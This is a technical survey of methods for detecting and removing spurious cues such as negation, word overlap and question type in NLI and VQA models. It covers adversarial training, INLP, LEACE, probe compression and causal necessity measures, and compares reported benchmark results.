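Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, applied the method, without the entropy term, to another implementation of UpDown. They held out 10% of the VQA-CP training data to measure in-distribution accuracy without retraining.

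| Benchmark | Training | Test | Yes/no | Other | Held-out training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v1 | Ordinary | 37.9 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 65.8 |
| VQA-CP v1 | Adversary | 45.7 | 77.6 | 27.0 | 46.9 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Ordinary | 38.8 | 41.7 | 44.6 | 67.8 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Adversary | 36.3 | 59.3 | 30.4 | 50.6 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Adversary, phased in | 42.3 | 59.7 | 40.8 | 56.9 |

The adversary lowered in-distribution accuracy by 11 to 19 points, and accuracy on "other" questions fell in every case. One regularised model answered "beach" when asked which animal was in the picture, so it was no longer matching its answer to the type of question. Grand and Belinkov take the 77.6% accuracy on yes/no questions as a sign that the model had partly learned to answer without priors. But inverted random guessing, which never uses the picture, scores 83.3% on yes/no questions in version 2.

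Training was also unstable because the reversed gradients added noise to the encoder's updates, and many runs diverged when the adversary's loss had a large weight. On version 2, it helped to train without the adversary for 2,000 updates and then raise *λ* gradually over the next 4,000. The delay did not help on version 1, where the priors are stronger, possibly because the model had already learned them before the adversary was introduced. Grand and Belinkov chose their settings on the test set, as earlier work had, so even the gains they report are probably too high.

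### Retrain the adversary after training

*On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to InferSent, which encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately. The adversary predicted the NLI label from the hypothesis vector. The model's accuracy on the SNLI test set fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%, and by the end of training the adversary performed poorly.

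A new classifier trained on the frozen encoder's hypothesis vectors scored nearly as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. The cue was still there, and the adversary had failed to find it because the encoder kept changing.

Part of the problem was the word vectors, which stayed fixed during training. Even when the encoder had random weights, a classifier could predict the label from the hypothesis 63.3% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most frequent label.

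In a second method, Belinkov and colleagues paired some hypotheses with random premises and reversed the gradient on those pairs. Stronger settings removed more of the cue, but even the setting with the best validation accuracy lowered the SNLI test score to 78.3%. Accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6% on SNLI-hard, the test examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, although a debiased model should do better there.

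Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, used up to 20 adversaries at once. After training, they froze the encoder and trained 20 new classifiers to predict the label from the hypothesis vector. They reported the accuracy of the best one, which is shown in the table.

| Length of the vector | No adversary | 1 | 5 | 20 |
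|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65 | 44 | 42 | 44 |
| 512 | 65 | 52 | 45 | 44 |
| 2,048 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 53 |

Longer vectors needed more adversaries, and even 20 left much of the cue in vectors of 2,048 numbers. All these classifiers were linear. With five linear adversaries and vectors of 512 numbers, a new linear classifier scored 44%, but a small non-linear network scored 66%. The cue was as easy to recover as before, but only with a non-linear classifier. Non-linear adversaries reduced the network's score to 60%.

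Stacey and colleagues also tested their models on 13 datasets. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 points with 20 adversaries and 1.6 points with one. Most of the 2.5-point gain came from two datasets with low baselines, FN+ and SPR, which gained 12.2 and 13.5 points. Without them, the average gain was 0.6 points. On SNLI-hard, the gain over ten runs was 1.6 points and statistically significant.

### Project the cue out

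Projection needs a label for the cue on each training example, which a program can supply for negation or word overlap. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the cue from the representation *h*. Call its weights *w*.
2. Remove the part of *h* that lies along *w*: *h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h* / *w* · *w*) *w*. This classifier can then no longer tell examples apart.
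3. Train a new classifier on *h*′ and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing. Multiply all the projections into one matrix, *P*, and replace every *h* with *Ph*.

The repetition is necessary because several directions can each carry part of the cue. Suppose that *h* has only two numbers, and that hypotheses A and B contain "not" while C and D do not:

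| Hypothesis | "Not" | Original | After one INLP step | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | (4, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 2) |
| B | Yes | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| C | No | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| D | No | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

The linear classifier with the widest gap between the two groups uses only the first number, so *w* = (1, 0), and the projection sets that number to zero. The second number still averages 2 for examples with "not" and 0 for those without it, and a new classifier can label three of the four examples correctly. A second step would set this number to zero too, leaving no information. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so more steps are possible, but each step can delete other information along with the cue.

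Removing one well-chosen direction can be enough to hide a cue from linear classifiers. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed gender from word vectors by projecting out the difference between the two groups' means. This single step hid gender from such classifiers about as well as 35 steps of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of random words less.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also needs only one step. Let *δ* be the difference between the mean representations with and without the cue, *μ* the overall mean, and *Σ* the covariance matrix of *h*. For a cue with two values, the formula is

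*r*(*h*) = *h* − *δ* · [*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)] / [*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*δ*].

In the example, *δ* is (4, 2) and *μ* is (1, 1). The formula subtracts (2, 1) from A and B and adds it to C and D. Both groups then have the same mean, while A and C remain distinct from B and D. *LEACE* (2023) explains that the method needs cue labels to fit the formula but not to apply it to new examples. A variant, Oracle LEACE, also uses the label of each new example and makes a smaller change. It would suit negation, which a program can detect at test time.

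### What the linear guarantee covers

After LEACE, the representation is *linearly guarded*: no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the representation, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. Among all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift, LEACE achieves this with the smallest mean squared change, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026). The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the formula, and it leaves several gaps:

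- **Non-linear classifiers** can still find the cue, and so can any non-linear layers that follow the edited one.
- **Rankings** can still reveal it. Suppose that four examples with the cue score 3, −1, −1 and −1 on some direction, and four without it all score 0. Both groups average 0, but an example without the cue outranks one with it 75% of the time. A threshold of −0.5 even classifies seven of the eight correctly.
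- **Differences within a label** can remain. If contradictions average +1 with "not" and −1 without it, and all other pairs do the reverse, the overall means can be equal. Anyone who knows the label can still read off the cue.

Other methods address some of these limits. *Shielded Representations* (2023) projects along the gradients of a non-linear probe instead of the weights of a linear one. R-LACE, described in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), combines the two approaches in this section. It trains a linear adversary to predict the cue, and trains a projection that can remove only a limited number of directions to prevent that prediction.

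### Measure what a probe can still read

The simplest check is probing accuracy, the share of examples for which a new classifier identifies the cue. But two probes can reach 90% when one needed 100 examples and the other 10,000. *Compression* takes this into account by asking how many bits it takes to transmit the cue labels to someone who already has the representations:

compression = bits without the representations / bits with them.

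Suppose that a sender must transmit yes-or-no labels for 1,000 examples, and both labels are equally common. Without the representations, each label takes 1 bit, for a total of 1,000 bits. With the representations, the sender transmits the first 100 labels at 1 bit each and trains a probe on those examples. Each label in the next block takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability that the probe assigned to the correct label. After each block, the sender retrains the probe on everything sent so far. If the first 100 labels take 100 bits, the next 100 take 50, the next 300 take 90 and the last 500 take 100, the total is 340 bits and the compression is 1,000/340, or about 2.9. A compression of 1 means that the probe extracted no useful information from the representations.

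Mendelson and Belinkov used this measure on BERT models trained on MultiNLI. One linear probe predicted whether all the hypothesis words appear in the premise (overlap), and another predicted whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. The HANS columns show accuracy on the non-entailment pairs for the matching heuristic. *Debiased focal loss* reweights examples by multiplying each one's loss by (1 − *b*)^*γ*, where *b* is the biased model's probability for the correct label.

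| Model | Overlap, compression | Overlap, probe accuracy | Overlap, HANS | Subsequence, compression | Subsequence, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training on MultiNLI | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts, known cue | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Confidence regularisation, weak model | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
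| Debiased focal loss, weak model | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

Ordinary training made both cues easier to extract, and every debiasing method made them even easier to extract. Compression rose further when Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiasing by raising *γ* from 1 to 4. The effect seems specific to the cue, because compression hardly changed on nine tests of other properties, such as the tense of the main verb.

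They also measured the correlation, across methods, between compression and the gain on shifted tests. It was between 0.29 and 0.76 for six of the seven combinations of dataset and cue, and −0.26 for the seventh, negation on MultiNLI. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level. The evidence that the best methods make the cue easiest to extract is therefore weaker than the evidence that debiasing makes it easier to extract.

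Even that does not always hold. On SNLI, for example, confidence regularisation lowered the compression for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2, while accuracy on the matching HANS pairs rose from 48.4% to 62.0%.

### Push examples with the same cue apart

A method can also improve HANS scores while making the cue harder to extract. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, proposed debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), which changes the distances between representations during training:

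1. Train a small language model as the biased model. Collect the training examples for which it gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.6. In these, a cue probably points to the wrong label.
2. For each training example, pick 150 examples with the same label from this collection, choosing those least similar to it. Pull their representations towards that of the example.
3. Find the example with a different label that the biased model represents most similarly. Push its representation away, along with those of other examples with different labels.
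4. Add this contrastive loss to the ordinary loss, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

An entailed pair and a contradictory pair that both have high word overlap would therefore move apart in the representation, making overlap less useful for organising it. All the debiased models in the table used the same biased model.

| Training | Overlap, compression | Subsequence, compression | Negation, compression | MultiNLI | HANS |
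|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Reweighting | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 82.6 | 66.2 |
| Product of experts | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 81.6 | 67.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 84.2 | 64.9 |
| DCT | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 84.2 | 68.3 |

DCT was the only method that lowered compression, and it did so for all three cues without losing accuracy on MultiNLI. But it only weakened the cues. A probe still detected overlap 85% of the time, compared with 89% after ordinary training.

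DCT's lead on HANS also depends on its settings. The table uses the settings that scored best on HANS of those Lyu and colleagues tried. With other thresholds in step 1, DCT scored between 64.9% and 67.1%, slightly below product of experts.

### Why a probe can mislead

A probe can show that a representation contains a cue, but not that the model uses it. For example, the overlap cue was easiest to extract from the model trained with debiased focal loss, yet that model was the most accurate on HANS pairs where following the cue gives the wrong answer.

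A probe can also predict a cue from features that encode something else. In MultiNLI, hypotheses with negations often contradict their premises, so a probe can predict negation partly from features that encode the contradiction. To address a related problem, Mendelson and Belinkov probed the examples of each label separately, and they found the same trends.

The problem is more serious when the probe decides what to delete. Suppose that the first number in *h* encodes negation and the second encodes conflict, and that a probe for negation has learned the weights (2, 1) because the two go together in training. Projecting out this direction has the following effect:

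| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, no conflict | (1, 0) | (0.2, −0.4) |
| Conflict, no negation | (0, 1) | (−0.4, 0.8) |

The projection weakens the conflict feature, which the model needs, and leaves part of the negation feature. It also mixes the two, so a negation now counts as evidence against a conflict. LEACE has a similar weakness, because pairs with and without negation also differ in how often they conflict, and *δ* includes that difference.

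One remedy is to fit the probe or LEACE on a sample in which the cue is equally common for every label. Another is SPLINCE, which gives the same linear guarantee as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Neither remedy helps if the task needs the cue, because removing it then hurts performance, as Joshi and colleagues found.

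### Change the input and compare predictions

Editing the input can show whether a model uses a cue. This is straightforward when the cue has nothing to do with the task. For example, Joshi and colleagues added exclamation marks ("!!") to hypotheses in MultiNLI so that they usually appeared with the neutral label. Removing the marks should never change a prediction, so if it does, the model was using them.

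Negation needs more care because deleting "not" usually changes the correct label too. A useful edit must either remove the negation without changing the label, as in UNMASK, or change the label while keeping the cue, as in HANS.

Combining such edits with a probe separates cases that neither test can distinguish alone:

| | Label-preserving edits change the prediction | They do not |
|---|---|---|
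| **The probe finds the cue** | The model probably uses it | The cue is present but probably unused |
| **The probe finds nothing** | The probe is too weak, or the edits changed something else | The best available evidence of removal |

For the second row, the probe should be non-linear and at least as powerful as the layers that follow the representation. Otherwise, those layers may be able to use a cue that the probe cannot detect.

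## How to tell whether a cue can be removed without harming the task

Removing a cue is safe only if a model can do the task without it. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers call two different kinds of cue "spurious". One kind is like a film director's name, which may predict whether a review is positive. Changing the name doesn't change the sentiment, so a model can ignore it. The other kind is like the word "not" in NLI, which a model needs but must combine with the rest of the sentence pair.

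### Measure necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues separate the two kinds with a pair of measures from the study of causation.

The *probability of necessity* (PN) concerns examples that have both the cue and the label it predicts. It is the probability that the correct label changes if something else that fits the context replaces the cue:

PN = *p*( *Y*(cue replaced) ≠ *y* | cue present, rest of input, *Y* = *y* ).

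The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) concerns examples that have neither. It is the probability that adding the cue produces the label:

PS = *p*( *Y*(cue added) = *y* | cue absent, rest of input, *Y* ≠ *y* ).

Here *y* is the label that the cue predicts, and *Y*(…) is the correct label after the change. Averaging over many inputs gives one PN and one PS for the cue. Joshi and colleagues define a cue's spuriousness as 1 − PS, so any cue with a PS below 1 is spurious to some degree. Spurious cues with a low PN are irrelevant to the label, and those with a high PN are necessary but not sufficient for it.

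The probability of necessity (PN) of word overlap can be estimated by replacing words in the hypothesis and checking how often the label changes. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and the two sentences share most of their words. Changing "actor" to "teacher", "paid" to "liked" or "doctor" to "guard" in the hypothesis makes the pair neutral. Only a replacement with nearly the same meaning, such as "an actor" for "the actor", preserves the label. Most replacements change the label, so PN is high. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is low because HANS contains many pairs with complete overlap but no entailment.

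Joshi and colleagues also used a language model to fill in masked words in 20 random examples and labelled the results themselves. The first three PN values in the table come from that test. The other entries are judgements based on the definitions.

| Cue | Label it predicts | PN | PS | Can a model ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 0.8 | Low | No |
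| Word overlap | Entailment | 0.7 | Low | No |
| "!!" added to the hypothesis | Neutral | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| "Sleeping" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | Depends on the new verb | Low | No |
| Long hypothesis | Neutral | Depends on the edit | Low | The length, but not the added details |

With so few examples, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 means little, but both are far from 0.

The last row shows that PN depends on how one changes the cue. Rephrasing a long hypothesis more briefly keeps its label, but deleting the detail that made it neutral changes the label. The same applies to negation. Ravuru and Srivastava removed listed negation words from hypotheses without changing the label, usually by expressing the same meaning in other words. A model can therefore ignore any particular list of negation words, but it still has to use the meaning of negation.

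### Erase each kind of cue

If a cue is necessary for the task, removing it should hurt the model's performance. Joshi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large with word overlap and an artificial punctuation cue. They created the punctuation cue by adding "!!" to 25% of MultiNLI hypotheses and making 90% of those neutral.

Before erasing a cue, they fine-tuned the model on a subset of the data in which the cue did not predict the label. They then applied INLP, which repeatedly projects out the direction that best predicts the cue, to the model's 1,024-dimensional representation. As the erasure progressed, they trained linear classifiers to predict the cue and the NLI label. They measured task accuracy on minority examples, such as pairs with high overlap but no entailment.

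For word overlap, the probe's accuracy fell markedly after around 300 steps. Task accuracy fell with it, sharply on the minority examples and less on average. Erasing the punctuation cue had little effect on task accuracy. For negation, task accuracy stayed much higher than for overlap, then dropped suddenly.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the losses to *composite features*, which combine the cue with other parts of the input. If a model represents "not good" as a unit, for example, removing "not" also removes that unit.

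Some of the damage may come simply from removing so many dimensions. Each INLP step for a yes-or-no cue removes one direction, so 300 steps can delete 300 of the 1,024 dimensions. Deleting 300 random directions would show how much of the loss this explains. Negation had the higher PN estimate, but removing it did less damage for most of the procedure, so PN did not predict the size of the loss.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes a gentler form of erasure that can protect useful features that merely correlate with the cue, but not a cue that the task itself needs.

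### Balance the data instead

Balancing removes the cue's link with the label but leaves the cue in the input. Joshi and colleagues expected that, after balancing, a model would be equally accurate with and without the cue if the cue is irrelevant, but not if it is necessary.

One study divided MultiNLI into pairs where more than 80% of the hypothesis words appear in the premise and pairs where fewer than 20% do, and balanced the labels within each group. It then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on both. It repeated the experiment with hypotheses that contained "!!" and hypotheses that did not.

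The exclamation marks made little difference. For overlap, a model trained on the high-overlap group did poorly on the low-overlap group, especially on entailment, although overlap had never predicted the label in its training data. The two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap example may require only the knowledge that "the whole week" and "the entire week" mean the same, while a low-overlap example may require the knowledge that northern Canada is cold.

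Comparing accuracy across groups works better for punctuation than for directors' names, because the researchers added the punctuation themselves and the two groups were otherwise alike. A director's name is irrelevant to sentiment, but reviews of different directors' films may also differ in vocabulary, so unequal accuracy across groups does not prove that a cue is necessary.

### Expect necessary cues to stay readable

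Composite features could also explain why Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiasing can make a cue easier to extract. A probe can recover "not" from a feature for "not good", and a model that learns to handle negation properly needs more such features. Joshi and colleagues measured compression, which is higher when a probe can extract the cue more easily. *Group DRO* trains a model to reduce its loss on the group where it does worst.

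| Training | Negation | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subset | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

No method made negation or overlap harder for a probe to detect. A balanced subset or Group DRO made the punctuation cue, which is irrelevant to the task, much harder to detect, but debiased focal loss did not weaken it. Even after balancing, a probe still detected the punctuation marks 97.7% of the time.

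Joshi and colleagues isolated the effect by training small networks on synthetic sequences of ten symbols, with the presence of the symbol 2 as the cue. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols matched. In the other, the symbol 2 reversed the label. As the researchers weakened the link between cue and label, the cue became harder to extract in the first task but stayed easy to extract in the second, even when the link was gone.

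### Apply the test to VQA

In VQA, the type of question is a necessary cue. A constructed example shows what happens if a method removes it completely. Half of the questions ask for the colour of a banana, and the answer is "yellow" or "green". The other half ask how many bananas there are, and the answer is "one" or "two". Both answers to each question are equally common, and the picture always shows which is right, so a model that uses both question and picture can score 100%.

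A question-only model knows the type but can only guess between its two answers. Now require the main model's predictions to be fully independent of the question-only model. They must then have the same distribution for both types. Let *q* be the probability of each prediction:

- On colour questions, accuracy is at most *q*(yellow) + *q*(green).
- On number questions, accuracy is at most *q*(one) + *q*(two).
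- The four probabilities add up to 1, so average accuracy is at most ½.

With ten equally common question types that share no answers, the limit on accuracy would be 10%. Real question types often share answers such as "yes" and "no", which raises the limit. The same limit applies if the answer layer receives only a representation that is independent of question type.

Requiring predictions to be independent of the question-only model's output *within* each question type avoids the problem. That output is the same for every colour question, so any prediction, including the correct one, is independent of it. The requirement is then harmless, but it also removes nothing. It has an effect only when wording within a type predicts the answer, for example if questions about a "ripe" banana usually have the answer "yellow". Even correct predictions would then vary with the wording, so strict independence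 within the type would again reduce accuracy.

Another option is to subtract the question's direct effect on the answer, as Niu, Tang and colleagues did in *Counterfactual VQA* (2020). In the constructed example, a moderate subtraction lowers the scores for "yellow" and "green" equally on a colour question, so the choice between them still depends on the picture.

### Why a weighted penalty does less damage

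ReBias does not impose the strict condition that produces the 50% limit, because Bahng and colleagues use independence only as a weighted penalty.

The two models below show the difference in the constructed example, assuming a large batch and the simplified kernel from the coloured-digits example. The first separates all four answers. The second uses the picture to choose between the two answers for each question type but can't identify the type, so it splits its probability between one colour and one number.

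| Model | Accuracy | Task loss | HSIC with question type | Total with *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses question and picture | 100% | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Independent of question type | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The perfect model has the lower total until *λ* exceeds about 5.5. The threshold would differ with a real kernel, but a moderate penalty can leave a necessary cue in place. The penalty still discourages the use of that cue, so whether the model keeps it depends on *λ*.

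Removing a cue can harm image tasks too. A frog moved out of a swamp is still a frog, so the background has a PN of zero, but the swamp is useful evidence when the frog is blurred. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the feature occurs equally often with every label. It can also make a model more sensitive to other spurious features. They prove this for a type of linear regression and report similar results for non-linear models on toxic comments and on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs.

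Image classification depends less on the background than VQA does on the question. Most frog pictures still have a clear label without the background, but a banana picture has no correct answer without a question.

### The dispute over single-word correlations

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) claim much more broadly that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language-understanding task is spurious. They call a task a *competency problem* if each label is equally likely given any single feature. "Amazing" often appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader would also consider negation and sarcasm.

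One test for SNLI checks whether a word occurs with one label more than a third of the time, after correcting for the 28,000 words tested. A word that occurs 100 times is flagged if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. The test therefore flags common words such as "for" and "to" as well as "nobody". These small correlations also affect models. When a premise-hypothesis pair contained only a single word, a model trained on SNLI gave the word's associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for strongly flagged words than for weakly flagged ones.

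Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a word's correlation with the label is separate from its effect on the label. The next two cases adapt his restaurant review example.

Suppose that 75% of pizza reviews are positive, compared with 25% of sushi reviews. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, but it is a shortcut worth removing because replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" does not change the sentiment.

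Now suppose that "is delicious", "isn't delicious", "is disappointing" and "isn't disappointing" are equally common. Each word occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, so Gardner and colleagues' test finds nothing. But adding or removing the negation always reverses the label, so the negation has a PN of 1.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, use a similar example to show that balancing single words leaves correlations between word pairs and labels. A model could memorise that "not bad" is positive without understanding "not". If the pairs were balanced too, "not bad" would have to be negative as often as positive, which would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also consider some correlations useful when context is missing. By the same reasoning, "yellow" is a sensible guess for the colour of a banana in a black-and-white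 photograph.

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, reweighted SNLI's training examples to try to balance 3,866 words across the three labels. The average gap between each word's label shares and one third fell from 0.057 to 0.040. But for a sample of 200 pairs of neighbouring words, the gap between their label shares and the overall label shares rose from 0.059 to 0.122. RoBERTa-large models trained on the reweighted data still did better on test examples where a word had its usual label.

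The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" helps a system classify real reviews, and object to relying on it mainly in tests of understanding. Eisenstein's criterion is more useful for choosing what to remove from a model. He recommends concentrating on features that predict the label but do not affect it, and argues that identifying them takes knowledge of the task. These are cues with a low PN in Joshi and colleagues' terms.

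### Match the independence condition to the cause

Even for a cue that should not affect predictions, a researcher has to choose between independence overall and independence within each label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the choice depends on how the data arose. They call a model *counterfactually invariant* to a cue if changing the cue, with everything else fixed, never changes the prediction. Such a model must satisfy the following conditions:

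| How the data arose | Predictions are independent of the cue |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Within each label |
| The text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links cue and label | Overall |
| The text causes the label, and selection of the data creates a purely spurious link | Within each label |

MultiNLI belongs in the first row because workers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to match it. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty on the difference between its predictions for hypotheses with and without negation words. Comparing predictions within each label greatly improved worst-group accuracy and only slightly reduced overall accuracy. Comparing them across all labels together did not improve on ordinary training.

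Suppose that 58 of 100 hypotheses with "not" are contradictions, as are 293 of 900 without it. A perfect model predicts contradiction for 58% of the first group and 33% of the second. Making predictions independent of "not" overall requires these shares to be equal, which forces at least 25 errors. Making them independent within each label forces none, because a perfect model gives every contradiction the same prediction, with or without "not".

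The causal direction between text and label is not always clear. Eisenstein notes that a writer may start from a label, or an annotator may read the text and then choose one. Joshi and colleagues object that the approach mainly assumes cues are purely spurious, but negation often changes the correct NLI label.

The same limit applies to VQA. People answered after seeing the question and the picture, so the input causes the label, and a hidden common cause would require the model's predictions to be independent of the cue overall. For question type, that condition limits accuracy to 50% in the constructed example. The theorem describes models that are invariant to a cue, but a VQA model should not be invariant to question type. Veitch and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend their method to question answering.

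Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, replace invariance with a target. A rating such as "8/10" can mislead a model if the rest of a review is negative, but it helps if the text is ambiguous. They estimate *τ*, the average change in the correct label when the feature is added, and one version of their method penalises

( *f*(with feature) − *f*(without feature) − *τ* )².

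This suits a feature that usually pushes the label in one direction, which negation often doesn't do. In the balanced restaurant reviews, adding "isn't" makes half the sentences negative and half positive, so *τ* is zero. The penalty would then train the model to ignore a word that changes the correct label every time.

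## What happened when image debiasing methods were applied to questions and text

The experiment that Bahng and colleagues suggested in 2020 may never have been published. A limited keyword search of preprints found no study that trains a VQA or NLI model with ReBias or any other HSIC penalty against a biased model, but the search did not follow citations or cover the wider web. The closest match was FairerCLIP, but Dehdashtian and colleagues apply it to CLIP's zero-shot classification, which involves no training on the task, and not to VQA.

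The remaining evidence is indirect. Two teams tried HEX on NLI. Other teams compared methods that rely on groups of examples, first on VQA and later on text.

### HEX on NLI

Zhou and Bansal tested HEX on two cues in MultiNLI: words that suggest a contradiction, and word overlap between the sentences. Their main model encoded each sentence separately with a three-layer BiLSTM, a network that reads text in both directions. The biased model was a bag-of-words network.

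Each cue has its own balanced test, built from MultiNLI examples. Every hypothesis in the first test contains "not", "no", "any", "never" or "anything", but only half of the pairs are contradictions. In the hard half of each test, the cue points to the wrong label. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | HEX |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 69.8 | 68.4 |
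| Contradiction words, whole test | 70.5 | 72.6 |
| Contradiction words, hard half | 45.7 | 56.3 |
| Word overlap, whole test | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| Word overlap, hard half | 59.4 | 69.3 |

HEX gained about 10 points on both hard halves and lost 1.4 points on MultiNLI. A model with two BiLSTM layers showed similar gains.

Scores on the full tests changed much less, so the model must have got worse on the easy halves. If the halves are equal in size, its accuracy on the easy half fell from 95.3% to 88.9% for contradiction words and from 93.2% to 80.9% for overlap. For overlap, that loss is larger than the gain on the hard half. Part of the improvement may therefore come from predicting entailment less often, as with product of experts on HANS.

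HEX still did better than the alternatives Zhou and Bansal tried. Adding 20,000 copies of training examples that go against the contradiction-word cue raised accuracy on the hard half for that cue from 45.7% to only 49.0%. Using an adversary that tried to predict the label from individual word vectors raised accuracy on that half by about four points, but lowered it by about two points on both the hard half for overlap and MultiNLI. Zhou and Bansal point out that changing the word vectors can't remove the overlap cue, because the layers above can still detect whether the same vectors appear in both sentences.

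An earlier study concluded that HEX with a bag-of-words model was promising, but left models such as BERT to future work. Bhargava and colleagues then applied HEX to BERT-base, using a similar biased model. BERT-base trained this way scored 56.3% on MultiNLI, compared with 83.7% with ordinary training. On HANS it scored 50.6%, which is close to chance, compared with 54.0% with ordinary training.

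A model that loses 27 points on MultiNLI has hardly learned the task, so this result says little about whether HEX removes cues. It does show that the method failed in this setup, and there are at least three possible reasons:

- **The architecture.** The single vector that HEX works on in BERT may contain more information about the predicted label than about the sentences, which would leave little to debias. Bhargava and colleagues attribute this explanation to Zhou and Bansal and consider their own result consistent with it.
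- **The training code.** The HEX result comes from one run with a widely used software library. With the same library, a BERT model that encodes the two sentences separately scored 58.9% on MultiNLI. The team's own training code raised that model to 76.5%, but they report no HEX run with it.
- **The test.** HANS contains grammar that is rare in MultiNLI. Even with the better training code, the BERT model with separate encoders scored only 51.3% on it. Zhou and Bansal's BiLSTM models, which they did not test on HANS, might also have done poorly.

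Running HEX on the BERT model with separate encoders, using the better training code, would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Seven methods on faces, digits and VQA

In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) tested seven debiasing methods on both images and VQA. Within each dataset, every method used the same network and the same procedure for choosing settings.

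Five of the methods need a label for the cue on every training example. In CelebA, for instance, the task is to decide whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the cue is gender. Hair colour and gender together define four groups, and the smallest, blond men, makes up 0.86% of the training images.

*Group DRO*, short for distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

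min over *f* of max over *g* of *L*ᵍ(*f*),

where *L*ᵍ is the average loss in group *g*. Suppose that the loss is 2.0 for blond men and 0.1 for everyone else. The average over all images is only 0.12, so ordinary training has little reason to improve on blond men. Group DRO works on the 2.0.

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) treats the groups as separate environments. It looks for a representation from which one final classifier is the best choice in every environment. The usual approximation adds a penalty to the loss in each environment *e*:

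*L*ᵉ(*z*) + *λ* · ( d*L*ᵉ(*wz*)/d*w* at *w* = 1 )².

The penalty is zero if multiplying all the scores *z* by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss. Suppose 90% of examples containing "not" are contradictions in one environment and 70% are in another. A model that predicts from "not" alone can't have the right confidence in both, so it is penalized unless it learns to ignore the word.

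The table describes the other methods and gives the results. Each CelebA score is the mean accuracy over the four groups. Each GQA-OOD score is the mean of the accuracies on common and rare answers, and the main model for GQA-OOD is UpDown.

| Method | How it works | Cue labels | CelebA | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | No | 80.3 | 44.8 |
| Group upweighting | Divides each example's loss by the size of its group | Yes | 87.4 | 30.0 |
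| Group DRO | Minimises the loss of the worst group | Yes | 88.5 | 26.4 |
| RUBi, modified | Masks the scores with a branch that sees only the cue label | Yes | 87.2 | 24.1 |
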